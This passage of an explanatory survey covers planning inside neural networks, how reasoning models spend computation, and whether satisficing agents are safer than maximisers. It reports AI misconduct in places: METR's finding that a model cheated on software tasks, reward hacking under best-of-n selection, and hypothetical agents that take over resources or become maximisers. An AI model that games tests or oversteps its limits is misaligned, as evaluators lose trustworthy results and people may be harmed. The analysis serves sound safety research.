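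Much of that state consists of grids with one value for each square of the board. The researchers call 59 of the 96 grids path channels. In these, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move from there in a certain direction. Together the path channels contain a route, which the network builds in four steps.

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
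2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route emerge.
4. If two routes for the same box remain, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

To test whether the network relies on these plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves. The share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing the same number of path channels, picked at random, lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Changing the values in the channels for box and player movements made the network take a different move 88.1 per cent of the time. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when the researchers strengthened the connections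 that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level, which it could hardly have done from memorised routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment, and therefore that such mesa-optimisers exist. As evidence that the network has its own objective, they point to a small mismatch with the training reward. The reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but the values in the network's path channels don't depend on a plan's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because a shorter path connects to the target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer route.

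The evidence for planning is convincing, and the researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately. The claim about an objective depends more on definitions. The network's "value function" is the same set of values that stores the route, and the tests they describe change its route but not its goal. The network does not do general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, because it can only plan Sokoban. Each step in its planning is also a simple local rule, such as "if the plan moves right from this square, mark the next square too", so the middle position is literally true of this network at least.

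### Planning ahead in text

A language model could in principle choose each word without looking ahead. Rhyme is a convenient test of whether it looks ahead, because the end of a line constrains the words before it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models from three families the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and examined their internal state at the line break, before the second line began.

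Ma and Rui first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal state. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the state at the line break than from the states at the words just after it. A model may not use all the information it contains, so they then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of trials. It had almost no effect in any other model, including Llama 3.1 70B. Those models relied on the word "fright" itself as they wrote. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78, but the contrast between the models is clear.

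Carrying a rhyme forward is planning in a weak sense, since the model need not have compared different endings. An earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to showing such a comparison. As Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the model had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", and both "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside it before it began. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the experimenters suppressed its internal representation of that word, it used "habit" instead.

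Nainani and colleagues ran a similar test on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. They counted something as a plan only if suppressing it removed the later word and also changed the words leading up to it. The model completed the couplet with "habit", but they found no such plan, so it had apparently chosen the rhyme only when it got there. Yet the same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which is item 1 in the code. It was already preparing that "1" when it wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

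### What reinforcement learning changed in noughts and crosses

Developers use reinforcement learning to turn language models into reasoning models, so it matters whether this training adds search or better rules. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best move in noughts and crosses. The trained models found it between 27 and 76 per cent of the time, compared with at most 8 per cent for the original models when made to answer in the same format.

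Training changed the models' internal representations much less. Probes identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed with perfect accuracy both before and after training. Training made the stage of the game more prominent in the middle layers. Probe scores for strategic situations, such as having to block a line, and for the symmetries of the board changed by at most 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' moves were consistent with these results. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a board, a model chose the corresponding move only about 57 per cent of the time. When they drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent.

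They also tested activation patching on 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. Copying a late layer's state from one board to the other switched the model's move to the first board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they copied nothing. Copying the middle layers' states had no effect, so the model did not select its move there, even though training had made some features more prominent in those layers.

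Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning taught the models to make better use of what the prompt already contains, rather than adding strategic concepts. The probes support that for these concepts and models, but they don't rule out search, because Nagar and Tan took their readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that this would miss anything that happened while the model was writing. The game also has only 5,478 possible positions, so a model has little need to search.

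### Search written out in a reasoning trace

Search can be visible in a reasoning trace. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play one another at four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full traces they could obtain, they used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 traces into search trees of every move and reply the model had considered. They confirmed that these trees were accurate by comparing them with trees made by people.

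Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also won more at high effort than at medium effort, with nothing else changed. Chen and colleagues found that breadth (the number of first moves a model considered) predicted winning, but depth (the number of moves it looked ahead) added no predictive power once they accounted for breadth. Average depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, whereas earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for human players. This comparison is rough because the human estimate came from a statistical model of players' choices.

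The models also made little use of the depth they had. Suppose move A looks worth 5 right after it is played, but the opponent's best reply lowers this to −3. Move B looks worth 3, and no reply lowers it below 2. A player who takes the replies into account chooses B, and a myopic player chooses A, even after writing down the damaging reply. Chen and colleagues fitted both kinds of player to the models' moves. The myopic player predicted moves better for every language model they could fit. When only one of the two predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic player 1,236 times and the other player 512 times.

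The researchers then deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose again.

| Deleted from the trace | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and everything on the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs looking one move ahead | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Final decision and everything on the main rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

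The written reasoning clearly affects the choice. But once the paragraphs about the immediate move had been restored, also restoring the deeper analysis made a difference of at most 2.1 percentage points. One possible weakness is that a paragraph about the immediate move may contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The results from the fitted players make this less likely, because deeper analysis should then have helped predict the moves.

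Comparing several moves and picking one is search, even if it is only one move deep. So the study contradicts both the view that these models don't search and the assumption that a model's long analysis of future moves must have guided its decision. The study covers one game, which Chen and colleagues chose because the models had probably seen little of it in training. They suggest that ignoring deep analysis may be sensible for a model that often loses track of the board.

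### From small models to frontier systems

Outside software sometimes runs the search, as when AlphaGo Zero plays at full strength or a planner uses a heuristic written by a language model. In these cases people have written the search procedure and the test for success, and anyone with the code can read both. An agent built on a language model may combine all three kinds of search, for example by listing options in its reasoning and then calling a route planner. The system as a whole would still search even if its network contained only rules.

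Positive findings of search inside a network carry over to larger systems better than negative ones. The Sokoban network shows that ordinary training can produce a planner, and failing to find planning in other networks would not change that. But the network is small and recurrent and was trained on a single task, so it provides little evidence about how often language models learn to plan. The failure to find new strategic concepts in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

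We also can't simply extrapolate from a model's size. In Ma and Rui's experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters planned its rhyme at the line break, while one from another family with 70 billion did not. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the four-in-a-row tournament, but Chen and colleagues had to leave them out of the analysis because the models' developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Patching requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for closed models, so for now only the developers can test whether those models search internally.

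## Do reasoning models spend computation where it pays?

The language models that played four-in-a-row often wrote long analyses of later moves, but these analyses had almost no effect on which move the models chose. If intelligence means making the best use of limited computation, this waste makes a model less intelligent, even if its answers are good. Researchers can test how well a model distributes its effort by giving it more work than its computation budget allows.

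### Equal marginal returns

Suppose a model has 600 tokens for two questions. It answers question A correctly 90 per cent of the time with 100 tokens and 92 per cent of the time with 500. It answers question B correctly 20 per cent of the time with 100 tokens and 60 per cent of the time with 500.

| Tokens for A | Tokens for B | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0.92 + 0.20 = 1.12 |
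| 100 | 500 | 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 |

The extra 400 tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points on A and 40 on B, so they should go to B unless A is worth more than 20 times as many points.

In general, let v be the points for a question and p(t) the chance of answering it correctly with t tokens. In the best division of a budget, every question that receives tokens satisfies

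v · p′(t) = λ,

where p′(t) is the gain in probability from one more token and λ is the same number for all questions. If the gain were larger on one question than on another, moving a token to it would raise the total. A question on which even the first token would gain less than λ gets nothing. Like the rule for stopping an anytime algorithm, this one assumes that gains shrink steadily. Where they don't, the model has to compare whole blocks of tokens.

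The rule does not favour the hardest questions. If the extra 400 tokens raise the chance of solving a third question, C, only from 1 to 2 per cent, spending them on C is even less worthwhile than spending them on A.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) use λ as a penalty on computation. For each question, they choose the budget with the highest accuracy minus λ times the computation used, and they adjust λ until average computation fits the overall limit. In the example, any penalty between 0.02 and 0.40 for the extra 400 tokens gives them to B and not to A.

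Their claim that this gives the exact optimum for any budget is too strong. In the knapsack example with a limit of 10, a cutoff between 4.8 and 5 in value per unit of weight selects only the item worth 30, and a lower cutoff selects all three items, which don't fit, so no cutoff selects the best pair. With hundreds of questions this hardly matters, because the loss is never more than a single question could add.

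Under a deadline, the timing of computation also matters. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that reads four blocks of text, one per second, and then has half a second to answer a question about them. If the program knows the question from the start, it can count what it needs in a quarter of a second per block. If the question comes after the last block, it is too late to start counting. The program can still answer on time if it has indexed everything in each block as it arrived, though indexing takes three times as much work per block as counting.

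### Exams with a shared budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, along with one token budget for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The researchers used 50 exams of each length and reused the same questions with different orders and point values. Five of the seven were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

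They correlated the number of tokens used on each question with the question's position, difficulty and value. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones. They used more tokens on harder questions, but this relation weakened as the exams grew longer and the budget tighter. Fan and colleagues infer that a model keeps working on a hard question once it has started, rather than allocating more effort to it in advance.

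The five open models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams and 40 per cent in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams.

Reaching few questions would be fine if they were the ones that offered the most points per token. To estimate points per token, Fan and colleagues let each model try every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In ten-question exams with random point values, 59 per cent of the questions that the models worked on were among the best by this measure, exactly the share expected by chance, while 76 per cent were among the earliest in the exam. Nearly a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the 40,960-token budget.

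A model loses nothing by working in order when all questions carry the same points and it can't judge a question's difficulty until it tries it. The model also wrote one continuous trace, without a count of the tokens it had used. But neither of these justifies ignoring the point values, which were listed next to the questions.

The effect of this behaviour on scores depends on the length of the exam. Fan and colleagues compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 20, they scored 5.0 points lower on average, and all seven did worse. Separate prompts also stop questions from interfering with one another, so bad allocation doesn't explain all of that loss. The order of questions could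 matter more. When easy questions carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points less with the hardest questions first than with the easiest first. Most of the smaller models scored about the same either way.

Telling the models to plan their token use raised the open models' coverage of the longest exams from 40 to 54 per cent, but the link between effort and point value became even weaker. The models spread their tokens more evenly but did not direct them towards questions worth more points.

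The same habits appeared in a test on predicting the output of short programs, where the budget covered about three questions. The study did not include the strongest closed models, which may ration computation better.

### Choosing a method within one problem

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, February 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. It argues that resource rationality emerges in language models simply because they reason at length, even without a reward for saving computation.

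The puzzle has between 3 and 16 variables, each on or off in every trial. Two of them determine the outcome through a known logical rule, and the model must find which two. It can check each pair in turn against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit. The second method requires the model to keep track of all the remaining pairs.

How well elimination works depends on the rule. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs. Suppose the outcome is on in a trial where eight variables are on. That leaves 28 possible pairs if the rule is "both must be on" but 64 if it is "exactly one must be on", so each trial helps much less under the second rule.

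Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such puzzles to two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, and to two related models without the same reasoning training. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they switched to elimination. Under the "exactly one" rule, the DeepSeek models switched less often and the Qwen models hardly switched at all. The traces grew longer with more variables and more trials, and were longest for the "exactly one" rule and its opposite. DeepSeek R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout.

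This is good evidence that the models' methods vary with the problem in a sensible direction. But another language model classified the methods, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. The number of pairs and trials also accounted for little of the variation in method (pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit).

This evidence is not enough to support the claim about resource rationality. We would expect longer traces when there is more to check, and the models had no other use for their tokens. To show that a model had chosen the better trade-off between accuracy and length, the researchers would have had to make it use the other method on the same puzzles and compare the results. Hu and colleagues themselves offer another explanation, that the traces grow because the models have trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

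The two studies conflict in their conclusions more than in their data. Fan and colleagues also found that harder questions received more tokens, at least when the budget was not too tight. But Hu and colleagues studied how a model works on a problem it has already taken up, while Fan and colleagues studied whether it should have taken up that problem at all, which depends on what the same tokens could achieve elsewhere. A model can work well on individual problems and still divide its tokens badly among them, like a student who uses sensible methods on each exam question they attempt but runs out of time halfway through.

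### Recognising a simple task

An agent that edits software faces a similar choice when it decides how many files to read. Yin and Feng (2026) propose in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* that the agent first estimate how much of the project a change affects, then make the smallest plausible edit, and read more only if a test fails. They report that this reduces cost by 85 per cent.

That figure comes from a simulator with no language model, and it compares Yin and Feng's procedure with one designed to read every file before each of 121 edits. Compared with a procedure that reads only the files a search turns up and those connected to them, theirs saved 16 per cent. The simulation is more useful for showing why a rough estimate can be enough. When Yin and Feng reworded the tasks to mislead the estimator, its accuracy fell from 85 to 67 per cent, but the procedure used only 9 per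 cent more computation. Every edit still succeeded, because the tests caught the underestimates and the procedure could then read more. Without that option, success fell to 85 per cent.

They also ran a small test in which a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made five changes to a ten-file software library, three times under each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Files read | Tokens | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
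| Read everything first | 2.0 | 98,611 | 80% |
| Ordinary agent loop | 2.0 | 83,878 | 100% |
| Estimate first | 1.7 | 80,503 | 93% |

Even when told to read everything, GPT-4o opened only one to four files. On the two simplest edits, it used about 4,000 to 5,400 tokens under all three prompts. The prompt to estimate first saved many tokens on one medium-sized task but used the most on another. The only failed run under that prompt hit the provider's usage limit, as did one of the three failures under the thorough prompt.

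With 15 runs per prompt, a 4 per cent difference from the ordinary loop could easily be due to chance. The test also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that doesn't produce a long reasoning trace before answering. The result suggests that models don't inevitably read far more than necessary, but it is little evidence of whether today's reasoning models can identify simple tasks.

### Giving computation a price

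If a model doesn't allocate computation well, a separate program can do it. Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict how many answers a model should produce before taking a majority vote, using easily computed features of the question such as its length. On 200 competition problems, DeepSeek-V3 got 56.2 per cent right when the classifier chose the number of answers, with an average of at most two per question, compared with 51.7 per cent when every question got two.

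Giving every question two answers is a weak baseline, though, because there is no majority when the two answers differ. The largest reported gain, 12.8 per cent, also relies on this baseline. Under a budget of three answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4 per cent, against 49.1 per cent for a uniform method that used only two because three was not an available option. Assigning budgets at random used nearly three answers on average and scored 51.5 per cent, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about four percentage points.

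Another remedy is to penalize computation during training. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) reward each reasoning trace for its value of computation, which is the amount by which it raises the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. Models trained repeatedly on their own best-scoring traces used 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens than with the usual step-by-step methods, at similar accuracy.

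In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead have the model predict its success and remaining length while it writes. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, including some it never uses. They train the scores of these unused tokens to represent a probability for each combination of final quality and remaining length. The predictions therefore need no second model or extra pass through the network.

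The method needs to predict both an attempt's chance of being right and how many tokens it has left. Suppose one unfinished attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being right and 500 tokens to go, and another has a 60 per cent chance and 20,000 tokens to go. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the first is worth 0.495 and the second 0.40, although a confidence score alone would favour the second. The system runs up to eight attempts at once, and at each step continues those that maximise the expected quality of the best answer minus a penalty for computation and delay.

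A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 65.8 per cent with this method on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 53.1 per cent using majority voting and about the same amount of computation. On easy school problems, the gain was one percentage point. The forecasts are still rough. At the start of an answer, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed ones by 0.46 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. By the end, the same model distinguished right answers from wrong ones 88 per cent of the time.

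The simplest remedy is to choose the amount of reasoning before starting. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing one of three modes. A correct answer earned up to 1.3 points in the quickest mode, 1.2 in the brief mode and 1.0 in the long mode, but the rewards for the quickest and brief modes shrank with every token. The quickest mode gave the highest reward for correct answers up to about 800 tokens long, and the brief mode for those between about 800 and 3,000. During training, an answer that exceeded its mode's limit counted as wrong, so the model couldn't choose a shorter mode for the higher reward and then reason at length.

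On 500 held-out problems, mean length fell 41 per cent, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782, averaged over three training runs. The model chose the quick mode mostly for easy problems and the long mode for hard ones. Without further training, it used 76 per cent fewer tokens than the original model on school problems and 12 per cent fewer on the AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning.

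Part of the saving does not depend on choosing a mode for each problem. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always used the same mode, and estimated from these that a fixed amount of reasoning would need about 3,570 tokens to reach the same accuracy, 27 per cent more than the adaptive model. So roughly 1,230 of the 1,985 tokens saved could have come from training the model to reason more briefly on every problem, and the other 760 came from adapting to the problem.

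Their first attempt, on a number puzzle called Countdown, failed because the model always ended up using a single mode. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it failed. Since longer reasoning didn't help, the model had nothing to learn about when to use it.

Any of these methods might fail the exam that Fan and colleagues set. They penalize computation, as the rule of equal marginal returns requires, but someone outside the model sets the penalty to suit the expected budget. Fan and colleagues cite one system, ROI-Reasoning, that trains a model to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, though the model must still take the questions in a fixed order.

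### Less effort on the hardest puzzles

The best-known claim that reasoning models misallocate effort comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). The researchers tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing, whose size they could increase gradually. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

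Cutting effort on a hopeless problem can be rational, as question C shows. But the models had no other questions to use the saved tokens on, so stopping early had no benefit unless they had learned in training to keep answers short.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that lists the language model Claude Opus as co-author, Lawsen (2025) objected that the tests measured something else. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. Writing them out at ten tokens a move takes about 330,000 tokens, several times the limit of 64,000. Models could write a program to generate the moves when Lawsen asked for that instead. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because no sequence of crossings satisfies the rules with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. The researchers had counted these puzzles as failures by the models.

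The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those cases, but the one about length explains less. The models were already failing at around ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within their output limits. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time.

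Small errors add up over such long solutions. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by making every move a separate request and choosing it by a vote among several responses. Their system completed the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It already had the rule for choosing moves, so the result demonstrates reliable execution, not the ability to find a solution. It does show that the point of collapse in the Apple study was not a fixed limit on language models, because using computation to check each move took them far beyond it.

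### Ability depends on the budget

A score on a hard test therefore depends on the model, its budget and how that budget is used. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported results on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved two of them under a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. Both counts are legitimate. The first is closer to what a user could expect on a known budget, and the second to what is possible when someone keeps trying.

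A model's chance of solving a problem can differ widely between one attempt and many, even if the model never changes. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, one attempt will usually fail, but 14 attempts will succeed at least once 51 per cent of the time, and 60 attempts 95 per cent of the time. This helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Experts or a proof-checking program can do that for a mathematical proof. For a business plan or a medical diagnosis, the user may have 60 answers and no reliable way to choose among them.

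## Is an agent that settles for good enough safer than one that optimises?

A user with 60 answers and no expert to judge them can have a second model score the answers, then pick the one with the highest score. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants. Good answers tend to score well, but some answers score well for other reasons, such as their formatting.

The main argument for agents that settle for good enough is that the harder an agent searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find an option that scores well but serves the real aim badly. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory, whose output is usually a fair guide to how useful it is to its owner. But a factory that makes an extremely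 large number of paperclips is probably bad for the owner.

### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Suppose that it ranks answers correctly except for the top 5 per cent, which are worthless. Any other answer is worth its percentile, so one that outscores 80 per cent of all answers is worth 0.8. The average worth of the answer returned is

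0.95ⁿ × 0.95 · n/(n + 1).

The first factor is the chance that none of the n answers is worthless. The rest is the average worth of the best answer when none is worthless.

| Answers compared | Average percentile of the score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Using extra computation to consider more answers improves the result up to four answers. With 50, the system returns a worthless answer 92 per cent of the time, even though its average score is almost perfect. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring method.

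Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true value has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise and then fall, as in the table, but can't recover afterwards. They also test a softer rule, which picks among the n answers with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). With λ at 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In a simulation where the score misled only in the top 5 per cent, from around 50 answers upwards the best λ raised the average true value by about 10 per cent compared with ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm for finding the best λ or n requires a sample of answers whose true value is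 already known.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the classic measurement of this effect. They let one "gold" reward model stand in for the user and optimised against imperfect proxies for it. They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's distribution of answers moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for 4 answers and 2.9 for 50. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score at first rose, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and later fell. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

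The turning point also depends on how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore examines how much divergence a developer should permit for a given number of human comparisons.

The effect is still easy to produce. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to questions with known correct answers. They compared the reward model's choices with those of two alternatives, both of which used a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is large on unusual answers, so it can serve as a penalty. One alternative subtracted this penalty from the reward model's score, and the other used the penalty alone.

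| Per cent correct | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Score minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer worked best on the two harder tests. The reward model was also small, and a better one would probably mislead less, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

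An imperfect proxy can also be safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Suppose a score is the true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves of the same width, half of any score's excess over the average is real, however high the score, so searching harder keeps improving the result. If errors are occasionally enormous and true values never are, nearly all the highest scores come from errors. But an agent can't easily tell which case it is in, because enormous errors are too rare to show up in a small sample.

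### Running out of time and having enough

An agent may settle for good enough because it lacks the computation to do better or because its goal requires no more. People often confuse these two reasons because the behaviour can look the same.

An agent that is safe only because it is short of computation loses that safety when the shortage ends. An agent with only enough computation to compare four answers happens to be at the best point in the first table. On hardware ten times as fast, the same program compares 40 answers and returns a worthless one 87 per cent of the time.

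A satisficing agent, in Simon's sense, instead accepts the first answer that meets a standard set in advance. Suppose it draws answers one at a time and stops at the first with a score in the top 20 per cent. It needs five draws on average. A quarter of the answers it returns are worthless, and the average worth of all the answers it returns is 0.66, slightly better than with the best of four. Faster hardware lets the agent find an answer sooner but doesn't change the answer's quality.

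### What a threshold permits

The satisficer in this example draws its answers at random from ordinary ones, which limits how often it draws a bad one. But any answer that reaches the threshold counts as good enough, even a harmful one. An agent told to raise at least $1,000 for a charity can do so by selling cakes or by emptying someone's bank account. If it finds the second method first, it has no reason to look further.

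A pass mark on a test is a threshold of this kind. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means improving the result by using methods the task disallows or by exploiting faults in the test.

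| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement and thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The case doesn't establish whether the model searched for these shortcuts or applied learned rules, but it shows that there can be an easy way to pass where the evaluators wanted an honest solution, and an agent that aims only to pass has no reason to prefer the honest one.

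It is also hard to define "enough" when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent has to deliver 100 parcels by Friday and gets no credit for more. If it maximises the chance of delivering 100, there is no limit to the effort it might make, because it can always try to raise that chance from 99 per cent to 99.9, for example by taking over more vans. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance, it can stop there, but it has no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extravagant one.

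Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a satisficer may also have reason to build a maximiser or become one. An agent that always takes the best option will, on average, do at least as well as the satisficer by the satisficer's own measure. A self-improving agent might also find it easier to make this change than to solve the original problem.

In one example, an agent requires an average of 9 points. A coin toss gives it either 8 points or an offer of 9, which it can decline to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it first turns itself into a maximiser, it expects 9, which meets its requirement. But it could also meet the requirement by deciding before the toss to decline the offer, without changing anything else about itself. Armstrong's argument shows that a threshold rule permits building a maximiser. How likely a satisficer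 is to do so depends on the order in which it considers its options, which the rule does not specify.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that fills this gap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It then works in two steps.

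1. Rank the actions by estimated value.
2. Choose at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

The satisficer that took the first answer in the top 20 per cent was a quantilizer with q = 0.2, because it drew its answers at random from the language model.

Taylor's main result limits the harm this can do, even if nobody can measure the harm. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let c(a), which is never negative, be its harm. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever share is left.) Its probability p(a) of taking any action is therefore at most γ(a)/q, and

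Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If the base harm is 0.001, the limit is 0.01 for q = 0.1 and 0.1 for q = 0.01. If harm means the probability of a disaster, q = 0.001 gives a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing. The quantilizer reaches the limit when all the harmful actions are in the top fraction, as in the example with answers, where 5 per cent of all answers were worthless and q = 0.2 raised the share to 25 per cent.

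No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher estimated value. A rule that gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q would exceed the limit if all the harm lay in that action. The best a rule can do is therefore to give each of the highest-ranked actions exactly γ(a)/q until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

The bound also answers Armstrong's objection. If the base distribution hands control to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000, however highly it ranks that action. MIRI makes the more general point that maximising, which may be a good way to satisfice, isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize.

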